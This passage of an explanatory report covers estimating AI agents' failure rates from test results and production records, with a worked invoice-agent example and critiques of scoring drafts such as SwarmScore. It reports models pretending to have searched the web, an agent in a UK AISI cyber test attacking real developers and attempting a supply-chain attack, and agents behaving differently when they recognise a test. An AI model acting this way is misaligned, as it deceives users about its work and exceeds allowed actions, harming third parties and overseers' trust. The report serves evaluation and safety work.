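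The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the replay software and the live system. They estimate that a perfect copy of the live system would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5.

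Copying the live system is harder for an agent that uses tools. An invoice agent needs a bank and an accounting system, but a test can't let it move real money. For OpenAI's coding agents, Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate the tools' replies. They gave this model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool replies, and read-only access to network services. They then tested whether a third model could tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the second model had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

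Outside testers rarely have the data for this, because developers can't share private conversations. Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Predictions based on it were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data. Someone testing an invoice agent may have no public collection to use.

Replaying past transactions makes a test more realistic, but the replay contains no more attacks than the original record did. Testers could hide forged invoices among the replayed ones, so that the agent meets an attack during ordinary work. Some reputation schemes go further and send covert tests to agents already on the market.

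### A test that reached real people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) accidentally gathered some evidence about agents that can't tell a test from reality. AISI's technical paper, as quoted by Willison, reports that the 19 unauthorised actions described earlier came from 122 attempts at two cybersecurity challenges in July 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs. To the best of AISI's knowledge, nobody was harmed.

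The 9 in 43, or 21%, is not an estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do this at work. AISI explains in its *Incident Report* that it deliberately tests under permissive conditions, with internet access and some safety filters off. According to Cyber Daily, AISI had also set up the tasks incorrectly, so they had no apparent solution, and this pushed the agents towards more extreme methods. Real clients sometimes set impossible tasks too, but they don't usually ask an agent to break into a network.

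It is unclear whether the agent thought its targets were real. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (iTnews) quotes reasoning in which the agent concluded that the code-sharing site GitHub was "genuinely real", but it seems to have treated the developers there as part of the exercise. AISI's early analysis found "a mixed picture", according to *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* (Constellation Research).

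How much a firm can learn from the incident depends on whether the agent knew the developers were real. If it thought they were part of the exercise, it might leave people alone in a job it knew to be real. The firm has more reason to worry if the agent knew they were real people.

On 23 October, AISI published a follow-up study, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, on why Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that the target uses). In September, AISI had reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made such attacks without permission more often in simulations than earlier OpenAI models did. Newer models therefore don't always behave better in such tests, but simulations don't show what a model would do to a real supplier.

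Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more cases in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems during tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Dividing four by 481 million wouldn't give a failure rate, because most of the transcripts showed too little sign of internet access to need a closer look.

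These four cases show that an agent may do real damage while its instructions describe everything around it as a simulation. Testers usually worry about the opposite problem, that an agent will behave well because it has recognised a test. Ordinary work can also look like a test. GPT-5.2 labelled about one real conversation in 19 as a test, often because the user was trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. A real client might first send the invoice agent a few trial invoices with round amounts and a supplier called "Example Ltd". If these led the agent to treat the client's account as a practice system, it might check the next invoice less carefully, even though that invoice would move real money.

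## How can test results and a production record be combined in one estimate?

The invoice agent had ten severe failures in 500 test attacks and no recorded ones in 1,200 production jobs. Adding these up gives ten failures in 1,700 tries, or 0.6%, but that rate is of little use because it depends on how many attacks the testers ran. If they had tried only 50 and one had succeeded, the rate for the same agent would have been 0.08%. A useful estimate weights attacks by how often they occur in real work.

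### Exposure rate times attack success rate

For attacks, the calculation is

harm from attacks per job = exposure rate × attack success rate

If one invoice in 1,000 is an attack and 2% of attacks succeed, the agent pays a fraudster in 0.001 × 0.02 = 0.00002 of its jobs, or one job in 50,000. The table also shows two higher exposure rates, with a loss of $10,000 per successful attack.

| Exposure rate | Successful attacks | Expected loss per invoice | Chance of at least one in 1,200 jobs |
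|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50,000 jobs | $0.20 | 2.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 5,000 jobs | $2 | 21% |
| 1 in 20 | 1 in 1,000 jobs | $10 | 70% |

At the lowest exposure rate, the 1,200 jobs had only a 2.4% chance of including a successful attack, so the clean record provides almost no evidence about attacks. At the highest rate, the expected loss per invoice is more than the $8 the agent saves. Even if the agent never makes a severe mistake on an ordinary invoice, its expected losses exceed its savings once the exposure rate rises above 4%, or one invoice in 25.

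A good reputation can raise the exposure rate, because it brings the agent larger invoices for fraudsters to target and more clients who can be sent the same forgery. If the exposure rate rose from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20, expected losses would rise fiftyfold without any change to the agent.

The attack success rate can rise too. If every fraudster used the kind of forgery that worked 20% of the time in the earlier example, an exposure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean one successful attack in 5,000 jobs instead of one in 50,000. A firm can allow for this by multiplying the exposure rate by the success rate for each kind of attack, then adding the results.

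### Finding the exposure rate

The clean record puts only a loose limit on exposure. By the rule of three, the agent's overall rate of severe failures is at most 0.25%. If 2% of attacks succeed, the exposure rate could still be as high as 0.25%/2% = 12.5%.

Counting attempted attacks is much more informative than counting successful ones. Suppose auditors examined all 1,200 invoices and found no forgeries. The upper bound on exposure would then be 0.25%, and the estimated rate of successful attacks would be at most 0.25% × 2%, or 1 in 20,000. However, auditors may miss the most convincing forgeries, which are the ones most likely to fool the agent.

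If the auditors found one forgery, the firm could use a formula from Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?* They divide jobs into kinds and estimate each kind's share of future work from a log. If m of the M jobs in the log are of a given kind, its expected share lies between

m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s)

where s is a number of imaginary jobs that stand for what the firm believed beforehand. At the lower end none of the imaginary jobs is of that kind, and at the upper end all of them are. With one forgery in 1,200 jobs and s = 2, the exposure rate is between 0.083% and 0.25%, which gives one successful attack in 20,000 to 60,000 jobs. This range covers different starting beliefs but not the luck of the sample. An ordinary 95% confidence interval for one forgery in 1,200 runs from about 0.002% to 0.46%.

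Data from elsewhere can help estimate how often an agent will face some kinds of attack. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) studies how common hidden instructions are on the public web, who puts them there and how long they last. But an agent's exposure depends on what it reads, and few of an invoice agent's documents come from the public web.

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar calculation for chatbots, estimating how likely one is to break its safety policy in a given turn if a set fraction of its users are attackers. To estimate very small probabilities, it breaks a rare event into a chain of more likely ones. An event with a probability of 1 in 100,000 can become five steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10. With 20,000 samples per step, this takes 100,000 samples instead of about 10 million.

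When at least one user in 1,000 was an attacker, the method's estimates were within 2.6% of the reference rates on average, although the reference rates were uncertain by about 28%. With fewer attackers, most of the error came from harmless requests that the method mistook for violations. Similarly, if one invoice in 1,000 is forged and a checking program wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones, it will raise about ten false alarms for every forgery. The method also assumes the share of attackers, so a firm would still have to find its own exposure rate.

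### Adding discounted tests to the record

Before its release, the invoice agent also completed 400 simulated ordinary jobs without a severe failure. These jobs resemble real work more than attacks do, so a firm can add them to the record at a reduced weight.

The firm can do this with Bayes' rule, which updates a starting belief (a prior) in light of evidence. Suppose the firm starts as the beta formula does, with every failure rate p equally likely (a uniform prior), and counts each simulated job as a quarter of a real one, because simulated invoices may be tidier than real ones. The weight of each value of p is then proportional to

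(1 − p)^1,200 × (1 − p)^(400/4) = (1 − p)^1,300

With N effective clean jobs, the value that p has a 95% probability of being below is

1 − 0.05^(1/(N + 1))

For 1,300 jobs this is 0.230%, compared with 0.249% for the 1,200 real jobs alone. The simulated jobs change this figure much more when an agent is new.

| Clean real jobs | Real jobs only | Simulated jobs at a quarter weight | Simulated jobs at full weight |
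|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 2.9% | 0.74% |
| 50 | 5.7% | 2.0% | 0.66% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 0.99% | 0.50% |
| 1,200 | 0.249% | 0.230% | 0.187% |

The weight of one quarter is a judgement, and it matters a lot for a newcomer. After 1,200 real jobs, even full weight would not bring the bound close to 0.08% (1 in 1,250), the level at which the agent becomes worth hiring.

An established agent's production record is much more useful than its tests for estimating ordinary failures, but tests are much more useful for estimating successful attacks unless the agent is attacked often. If 1 in 1,000 jobs contains an attack, ordinary severe failures could occur in up to 0.230% of jobs, while the estimate for successful attacks is 0.002%. The firm would then reduce its uncertainty most by observing more ordinary jobs. If 1 in 20 jobs contains an attack, the estimate for successful attacks rises to 0.1%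 of jobs, and a better defence against forgeries becomes much more valuable.

A firm can use the same arithmetic for more than two kinds of job by multiplying each kind's share of the work by its failure rate and adding the results. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) does this for a single model, and Tunctürk and colleagues extend it to teams of agents. They tested three models on reading the official hazard statements for nine chemicals from saved web pages, and ran each model ten times per chemical. They assumed that 20% of future requests would be for chemicals with one hazard statement and 80% for chemicals with several.

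The estimated failure rate was 0.05% to 3.6% for the best model and 3.6% to 6.2% for a majority vote of all three. Letting the 20% vary between 5% and 35% widened the vote's range from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. Treating repeated readings of the same page as independent had a larger effect. When the team counted each substance only once, the best model's range became 0.4% to 33.5%, and its advantage over the vote was no longer clear.

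### Starting from partial beliefs

Before any evidence, a uniform prior treats a failure rate between 50% and 51% as just as likely as one between 0% and 1%, which few people would believe of an agent that had passed its tests. But fully specifying a different prior requires judging how likely every possible failure rate is, and when the record contains no failures, the estimate can depend heavily on those judgments.

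Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only a partial belief, such as being 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000. Many priors fit this belief, and the method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the claim the assessor wants to make (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*).

Suppose a firm has prior confidence θ that the failure rate is at most ε, and wants to show that it is at most some higher rate p. With a clean record, the worst prior puts the whole of θ at exactly ε and the rest just above p. An agent just above p is unacceptable, but only barely, so clean jobs do as little as possible to rule it out. After n clean jobs, the firm's confidence that the rate is at most p is then at least

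θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

The table applies this to the invoice agent, with ε set to 1 in 10,000 and p set to the break-even rate of 1 in 1,250. The rule of three requires 3,750 clean jobs to support the same claim.

| Confidence before any real jobs | Confidence after 1,200 clean jobs | Clean jobs needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 1,070 |
| 80% | 90% | 2,220 |
| 50% | 70% | 4,200 |
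| 10% | 20% | 7,340 |

A firm that starts out 90% confident could hire the agent now, while a sceptical firm should wait for about twice as many jobs as the rule of three requires. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for driverless cars. Kalra and Paddock's method requires 275 million miles without a death to show that the cars are as safe as human drivers. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than humans needs only 69 million miles, but one who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million.

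The prior confidence therefore needs good evidence. The 400 simulated invoices couldn't justify 90% confidence, because they support an upper bound of only 1 in 133. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking how many similar systems that passed the same checks later proved to be as safe as intended. Agents for hire have hardly any such history yet. Another source of confidence is a safety mechanism simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly. This could be a separate system that brings a car to a safe stop or, for the invoice agent, the approved list of bank accounts.

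A record without failures, however long, cannot support a claim that the failure rate is below ε, because the assessor gave no grounds for believing in a lower rate. The method is also conservative once failures occur. In one of the paper's examples with 43 deaths, it requires about 16 times as many miles as the classical method.

An assessor can't reuse the worst-case prior for one claim when assessing another. Salako and Muhammad (2025) explain in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that a prior that is cautious about the failure rate may be optimistic about the chance that the next 1,000 jobs go well. They also cite work showing that small departures from independence between jobs can change the results significantly. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that if the prior evidence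 is weak, more successes can make a cautious assessor more doubtful, because the successes might only mean that the jobs were too similar to reveal the agent's faults.

### Updates, new clients and higher limits

The same approach can estimate how much an old record still counts after an update. Suppose an old version of a driverless car has covered 69 million miles without a death, enough to meet the target above. The new version needs no further miles if the assessor is certain that it is no worse than the old one. According to Zhao and colleagues, it needs about 19 million if the assessor is 99% sure, and 170 million if 80% sure.

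The last figure is more than the old version originally needed, because the assessor was 90% confident that the old version was extremely safe but is only 80% confident that the new one is no worse, and has no separate belief about the new version's safety. Past a certain point, a longer clean record for the old version makes the new one harder to approve, because it becomes more plausible that the old version was nearly perfect, and so harder to show that the new one is no worse.

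*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives a numerical example of an unchanged car that has driven in winter and now has to drive in summer. Difficult conditions make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the assessor is 90% confident that the car is no less safe in summer. Under the paper's assumptions, 1,000 clean winter scenarios provide about as much evidence as 120 summer ones.

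That is a discount to about an eighth, compared with the quarter used above for simulated invoices. But a fixed discount would be misleading, because each additional winter scenario adds less than the one before. A firm that receives fewer forgeries than the agent's earlier clients could use the same reasoning. It would need evidence of how often it and those clients receive forgeries, and the 90% would still be a judgement.

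Assessors can also combine conservative estimates with gradual release. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", which limits risk early on and relaxes the limits as evidence of safe operation accumulates. For the invoice agent, a firm could cap the size of payments so that the expected loss at the upper bound never exceeds $8 per invoice. By the rule of three, the cap would be $800 after 300 clean jobs, $3,200 after 1,200 and $10,000 after 3,750. But a higher cap brings different invoices and perhaps more fraudsters, so clean small payments shouldn't count in full towards raising the cap.

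### Weighting each failure by how common its cause is

Importance weighting lets testers use unusually difficult conditions and still estimate the failure rate in ordinary use. They weight each failure by how common its conditions are in real work compared with the test:

estimated failure rate = (sum of the weights of all failures) / (number of tests)

weight = frequency in real work / frequency in the test

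The invoice agent's 900 tests included 500 forgeries (56%). If forgeries make up 0.1% of real invoices, each successful attack has a weight of 0.001/0.556 = 0.0018. Ten successful attacks give an estimate of 10 × 0.0018/900 = 0.00002, the same one in 50,000 as before. So multiplying the exposure rate by the attack success rate is a simple case of importance weighting. A single failure on an ordinary invoice would have had a weight of about 2.25, as much as 1,250 successful attacks.

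Researchers used this method to test driverless cars before anyone applied it to AI agents. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained simulated cars to drive normally most of the time but sometimes make a dangerous move near the car under test. The tested car crashed in 0.32% of these simulations, about 20,000 times as often as in simulations of natural driving. After the team weighted each crash, the estimated crash rate matched the rate in natural driving. To reach the same precision, the method needed about 91,000 simulated drives, compared with 190 million in natural traffic.

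This works only if testers know how often each situation occurs in real use, which Feng and colleagues could estimate from large collections of driving data. The test also has to include every situation in which the system can fail. If it leaves one out, the estimate assigns those failures a probability of zero. If it includes one too rarely, a single failure can get so much weight that the estimate becomes unstable.

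Importance weighting is less reliable for fraud than for ordinary difficulties, such as blurred scans or unusual currencies, because fraudsters choose the forgeries that work best. The frequency of each forgery therefore depends on the agent's own weaknesses, and it can change as soon as fraudsters discover one. Ordinary drivers don't look for a car's weaknesses in this way before cutting in front of it.

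*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to failures that happen by chance. An AI model's output is partly random, so it could pay the same invoice correctly a million times and incorrectly the next. Yang and colleagues adjust the model's internal parameters so that it fails more often, then weight each failure by how likely the original model was to produce the same output, relative to the altered model. If the original model would produce a bad output once in 100 million runs and the altered one produces it once in 1,000, each occurrence counts as 1/100,000 of a failure.

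The tests covered more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. In the setting where results were easiest to verify, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than one in 10 million, with training included. The estimates were still rough. For events that rare, they were typically within a factor of about 16 in 95% of repeated runs on GPT-2 Small, an old language model with about 120 million parameters. The largest model tested had about 2.6 billion parameters. Many of the events were also simple, such as the appearance of particular pieces of text, and easier to define than a fraudulent payment.

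In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model instead of training an altered one. They use the model's internal calculations to identify partial answers that seem likely to end in a failure, and repeatedly shift effort towards those answers. An operator who rents a closed model usually can't see those calculations or adjust the model's parameters, so the model's developer would have to make the estimate.

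### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

A small test may contain useful warnings even if the agent passes every part. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures how likely each test input is to produce a failure, not only whether it did so once. It then examines how the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of inputs grows.

Suppose testers try 100 forged invoices and work out the chance that each would fool the agent. The most dangerous one would succeed 1% of the time and the tenth most dangerous 0.1% of the time. If the testers ran each invoice only once, they would probably see no attack succeed. Jones and colleagues found that the negative logarithm of the highest success probability tends to shrink by a constant factor each time the number of inputs rises tenfold. Here, −ln(0.001) is 6.9 and −ln(0.01) is 4.6, so the factor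 is 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 for each further tenfold increase gives the following forecast.

| Number of forgeries | Success rate of the most dangerous one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 4.6% |
| 10,000 | 13% |
| 100,000 | 26% |

The real method fits a line to the ten highest values instead of two points. Jones and colleagues tested it on requests for harmful chemical and biological information, and on multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power. When they used 900 requests for harmful information to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, the method's forecasts of this risk were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

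These forecasts assume that test inputs and real inputs come from the same source and that attackers don't adapt. They could therefore be useful for ordinary invoices, or for fraudsters who send standard forgeries without learning from the results. They would be too optimistic about a fraudster who found the most dangerous forgery and sent it repeatedly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes forecasting when rare failures will appear at scale from estimating the probability of one particular failure.

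Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past usage and repeating the forecast after release, which could get more information out of a clean record. For example, the operator could rerun the agent's 1,200 past invoices 100 times each, with payments switched off. If the agent tried to pay the wrong account in five of the 100 runs on one invoice, its original success on that invoice was partly luck, which the record alone would not have shown. The 120,000 reruns would cost money, but the operator could stop early on invoices that show no errors, since the forecast uses only the highest risks.

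### Weighted sums and minimum requirements

Marketplaces may prefer a simpler method, such as scoring the record and the tests separately and adding the weighted scores. Suppose a marketplace gives 40% of the weight to the share of good jobs, 30% to the number of jobs and 30% to a safety test, each scored from 0 to 100. The number of jobs earns 25 points for every factor of ten, up to 100 points for 10,000 jobs. The marketplace approves agents with a total of at least 70. The invoice agent scores 20 on the safety test, where 60 is a pass.

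| Jobs completed | Share of good jobs | Points for number of jobs | Safety test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 50 | 20 | 60.8 |
| 1,200 | 99.5 | 77 | 20 | 68.9 |
| 10,000 | 99.5 | 100 | 20 | 75.8 |

With about 490 more jobs, the agent would reach 70 without becoming any safer. At 200 jobs a month, this would take less than three months. An operator could also fake the jobs for about $49 in commission, at the rates in the earlier example.

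Setting a minimum for each part prevents this, because extra jobs can't make up for a failed safety test. The marketplace could get the same protection while still using the sum by raising the pass mark to 88, which no agent can reach with less than 60 on the safety test. But then an agent with a perfect safety score and only 100 jobs, 99.5% of them good, would score 84.8 and fail.

*Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) compares a weighted sum with minimum requirements on 174 cases in which a system had to decide whether to let an agent act. In the weighted sum, each failed check added to a risk score, and the system refused the action if the score was too high. Of 114 settings for the weights and threshold, 30 gave the same decision as minimum requirements in every case, because failing any one check was enough for refusal. The published example settings were not among the 30. Both approaches refused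 two harmless actions because a detector mistook ordinary encoded text for a secret, so minimum requirements don't correct a faulty check.

A pass/fail limit can turn a small difference in test results into the difference between acceptance and rejection. Suppose the marketplace rejects any agent fooled by more than 10 of 500 attacks, or 2%. An agent with a true attack success rate of 1.5% would fail about one time in seven, and one with a true rate of 3% would pass more than one time in ten. The marketplace could run more attacks, or require the upper end of the estimated range for an agent's attack success rate to be below 2%. The second option would reject more good agents unless the marketplace also ran more attacks.

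A compromise is to multiply the parts instead of adding them, so that a low score pulls the result down more. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) does this with a weighted geometric mean. With the same weights as above, the invoice agent would get only 62 after 10,000 jobs. But if its safety score were 35, still well below a pass, it would get 73 and be approved. The paper therefore adds rules that block a release outright, including when evidence for a required part is missing. Without the rule on missing evidence, an operator might do better to skip a safety test than to fail it.

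### The case for a single number

Separate scores are more informative, but clients may not use them. In the eBay experiment, buyers seem to have looked only at the net score, not at the complaints behind it. *AgentAudit* (2026) argues that comparing ten scores across many agents is difficult, and combines them into one total while still reporting each part. If an agent scores below 30 for security or either of two other critical parts, its total can't exceed 30.

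This stops other strengths from hiding a critical failure, but it creates a sharp jump in the total. Under the weights above, an invoice agent with 10,000 jobs would get a total of 30 if its safety score were 29.9, and 78.8 if its safety score were 30. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) avoids the jump by capping the total at the lowest critical score, so the totals in this example would be 29.9 and 30. Clients could still rank agents by one number, and extra jobs couldn't raise that number above the safety score.

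*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) objects to averaging because different problems need different responses. A client might ask for a correction if an agent gave a wrong answer, but stop using the agent if it lied about its work. The paper reports each check separately and calls a result trusted only if it passes all of them.

Expected cost is a better single number than a sum of points, because its weights come from the client's situation. Suppose a rival agent makes minor errors in 2% of jobs, compared with 0.5% for the invoice agent, and each error costs $20 to fix. However, only 0.2% of attacks succeed against the rival, and each successful attack costs $10,000. The table leaves out severe failures on ordinary invoices, on the assumption that they are equally common for both agents.

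| Client's exposure rate | Invoice agent's cost per invoice | Rival's cost per invoice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $0.10 + $0.20 = $0.30 | $0.40 + $0.02 = $0.42 |
| 1 in 20 | $0.10 + $10 = $10.10 | $0.40 + $1 = $1.40 |

A client that rarely receives forgeries should choose the invoice agent, and one that often does should choose the rival, so no fixed set of weights could rank the agents correctly for both. The marketplace could publish the error rates and let each client enter its own exposure rate and costs. A client that can't estimate its exposure could try several values and see whether its choice changes. In this example, the two agents cost the same at an exposure rate of about 1 in 600.

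If one failure could bankrupt the client, it needs to consider the largest possible loss as well as the average cost. A small firm might accept an expected loss of $0.20 per invoice but not any chance of losing $500,000 at once. It could first set a minimum safety requirement or a payment limit, then compare costs only among the agents that meet it.

### Using incidents to choose tests, and tests to choose audits

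Each kind of evidence can also show where to look for more of the other. Four of the invoice agent's six disputes came from its 60 foreign-currency invoices. Testers could take one of these invoices and make 100 variants with different currencies, date formats and rounding. If the operator fixes the original problem and the agent still fails on 15 of the variants, the fix was too narrow.

The firm shouldn't add those 15 failures directly to the record, because testers chose the variants for their difficulty. If one real invoice in 300 is of this kind, a 15% failure rate on the variants adds 15%/300 = 0.05 percentage points to the overall error rate. The firm can also base tests on incidents involving other agents on the same model, but it has to estimate how often its own agent would face similar conditions.

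Test results can also narrow the part of the production record that auditors need to check. Suppose the only forgeries that fooled the agent in testing were invoices with new bank details. If 30 of its 1,200 real invoices had new bank details, auditors could check those 30 in five hours, instead of the 200 hours needed for the full record. If none of the 30 was forged, none of the 1,200 was a forgery of this kind, because the other invoices had no new bank details. The upper bound on exposure to this attack is therefore 3/1,200, or 0.25%, rather than 3/30. Since the attack works 20% of the time, it would succeed in at most about one job in 2,000.

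If auditors find a forgery among the 30, testers can use it to make more realistic attacks. They should withhold some of these attacks from the operator, who could otherwise tune the agent to all of them.

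## What do schemes that already use both kinds of evidence look like?

Most schemes that combine a production record with adversarial tests have only been proposed. The most detailed is SwarmScore, which Ben Stone of SwarmSync.AI describes in two Internet-Drafts. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes such drafts so that people can comment on proposed technical standards. Anyone can submit one, and the IETF does not endorse individual drafts like Stone's, which expire after six months unless the author replaces them.

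### SwarmScore's first version

*SwarmScore V1* (Stone, 2026) scores an agent from 0 to 1,000 on its last 90 days of work. Successful browser sessions earn up to 400 points and settled payments up to 600. Each part is a success rate multiplied by a volume factor, which rises steadily until the agent has completed 100 sessions or 50 payments.

The invoice agent does about 600 jobs in 90 days, and clients dispute 0.5% of them. If it works through each client's website, it scores 995, including 398 points from browser sessions. If it connects directly to the clients' accounting systems, it has no browser sessions and scores only 597. That puts it in the lowest tier, which Stone describes as "unproven, unreliable, or new".

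The score also determines how much of the client's payment the marketplace holds in escrow:

share held = 1 − score/1,250, with a minimum of 25%

The agent gets the rest immediately. At 995 points, it would receive $750 of a $1,000 payment before delivering anything, so a high score reduces the client's protection. Fifty clean payments are enough for full marks on that part, although by the rule of three they show only that the failure rate is below 6%. At the prices in the earlier example, faking them with 50 $2 jobs would cost $5 in commission and reduce the share held to 52%. Stone lists false buyers and floods of small transactions among the known attacks, and states that the score doesn't measure safety.

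### How the second version adds tests

Stone (2026), in *SwarmScore V2 Canary*, divides the 1,000 points into five parts.

| Part | Points | What earns them |
|---|---|---|
| Technical execution | 300 | Successful browser sessions |
| Commercial reliability | 300 | Settled payments |
| Operational depth | 150 | Jobs with many steps |
| Identity | 150 | Requests signed with a valid key |
| Safety | 100 | Resistance to adversarial prompts |

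The marketplace runs the safety tests, called canary tests, in separate sessions that no client pays for. Each session opens with three to five turns of realistic conversation, then gives the agent a prompt from a library of at least 50. A program checks the agent's reply for telltale patterns. If the program is less than 90% confident, at least three AI models vote on the result. The agent gets full marks for refusing, half marks for hedging and none for complying. Operators can appeal to a human reviewer.

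The abstract of *SwarmScore V2 Canary* called these tests "covert" in March, but the September revision calls them "controlled". Marketplaces have to tell operators that the tests take place, so presumably the tests are covert only in that the agent doesn't know which sessions are tests. An agent might easily recognise a test session if it has no paying client.

Testing becomes mandatory once an operator's agents have together handled 25 payments or 50 browser sessions in 90 days. Counting by operator stops anyone from avoiding tests by spreading jobs over many names. The invoice agent would reach 25 payments in about four days. A single escrow payment of $5,000 or more also triggers testing, but this threshold applies to the price of the job, so an agent that charged $2 to pay a $500,000 invoice would not trigger it.

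### Can good delivery offset failed safety tests?

Good delivery can offset failed tests in SwarmScore's point total, but not in its tiers. If the invoice agent works through a browser, averages ten steps per job and signs every request, it has 896 points before the safety part is counted.

| Safety result | Safety points | Total | Share of payment held | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed every test | 0 | 896 | 28% | None |
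| Half marks | 50 | 946 | 25% | Not defined |
| Not yet tested | 69 | 965 | 25% | None |
| Passed every test | 100 | 996 | 25% | Elite |

An agent that gives in to every attack loses only a tenth of the available points, and the marketplace holds an extra 3% of its payments. Once the invoice agent has 42 safety points, further improvement doesn't change the escrow. The tiers give better protection, because any agent with a safety score below 40 falls into the lowest one. However, the middle tier requires at least 60, and the draft doesn't assign a tier to an agent that scores between 40 and 59 but has a high total.

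An agent without enough test history gets an interim safety score of up to 70, based on the weaker of its two delivery results. The invoice agent would get 69, more than a tested agent that scored 65. The marketplace labels the score as inferred and keeps the agent in the lowest tier. The points still count towards the total, even though a record of ordinary deliveries is hardly any evidence of how an agent handles attacks.

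Averaging can also hide serious failures within the safety score. Stone gives a test a weight of 1.5 if failure could cost more than $10,000 or expose credentials, and 1.0 if it could cost $1,000 to $10,000. An agent that passed 16 tests weighted 1.0 and failed two weighted 1.5 would score 16/19, or 84, which is enough for the elite tier's requirement of 80.

The number of tests is small too. An agent needs only ten to get a score, and the draft's sample certificate has 18. An agent fooled by 2% of attacks would have about a 70% chance of passing all 18. Even if the tests are independent, passing all 18 gives a 95% upper bound of 15% on the attack success rate. The graders also judge only the agent's replies, not its actions.

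Some of the draft's arithmetic is wrong. In its worked example, an agent earns 9.0 of 12.0 weighted marks and scores 75. The weights actually add up to 10.1, so the score should be 89, which would put the agent in the elite tier instead of the middle one. The formula for operational depth gives zero points for an average below ten steps and at least 150 for ten or more, so the 112 on the sample certificate is impossible. The formula also has no cap, so an agent that averaged 20 steps would get 300 points. An agent could therefore earn more points by padding jobs with extra steps than the entire safety part is worth.

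These mistakes suggest that nobody had checked the text against working software. Some kind of SwarmScore service seems to exist, because Composio, which connects agents to online tools, lists a function for verifying a SwarmScore, but the listing doesn't show that anyone runs the safety tests. Stone plans a legal review, a review of the test library and a bias audit before any tests in production, followed by trials with volunteers. The drafts include no results from these steps. In March, Stone (2026) proposed SwarmScore to a community group at the World Wide Web Consortium, another standards body.

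### AGTP-TRUST leaves the formula open

*AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026) takes almost the opposite approach by letting each issuer choose its own formula for a trust score between 0 and 1. The specification is also an individual Internet-Draft, last revised on 30 October 2026, and is part of a proposed protocol for communication between agents. It specifies how to sign, date and exchange the scores. Hood models this on consumer credit, where several bureaus score the same person with their own methods. New agents start between 0.40 and 0.60.

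Hood defines five components: the origin of the agent's identity, technical proof of what software ran, behavioural history, reputation among other agents, and compliance with policy. None covers adversarial tests, although an issuer can add a component for them. Two issuers could therefore give the invoice agent very different scores if only one counted the ten successful attacks.

The behavioural history counts how often the agent tried to exceed its permissions or budget, which most transaction records leave out. If a bank blocked the invoice agent's attempt to pay an unapproved account, an ordinary log might still show a completed job, but Hood's scheme would count the attempt against the agent. Such near misses are more common than losses, so they can give an earlier warning.

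Hood also advises issuers against a plain average, because a very low score for identity or technical proof should dominate the result. This guards against impostors and altered software, but not against a correctly identified agent that runs the right software and accepts a forged invoice.

The timing rules need more work. Hood recommends that clients reject scores more than 30 seconds old when authorising a purchase, but that issuers refresh scores for such agents at least every five minutes. With a refresh every five minutes, a score would be recent enough to authorise a purchase only a tenth of the time. A fresh score may also rest on old evidence, since the invoice agent completes a job only about once every three and a half hours. Hood calls the document an early working draft and describes its components and calculation methods as placeholders.

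### AgentReputation matches the evidence to the job

In *AgentReputation*, Chishti and colleagues propose a separate "reputation card" for each kind of work. Stronger checks count for more on a card, so automated scans carry the least weight, automated tests carry more, and adversarial review by an expert carries the most. Rules based on the card then determine which jobs an agent can take, what data and tools it can access, how large a deposit it needs and how thoroughly to check its next job.

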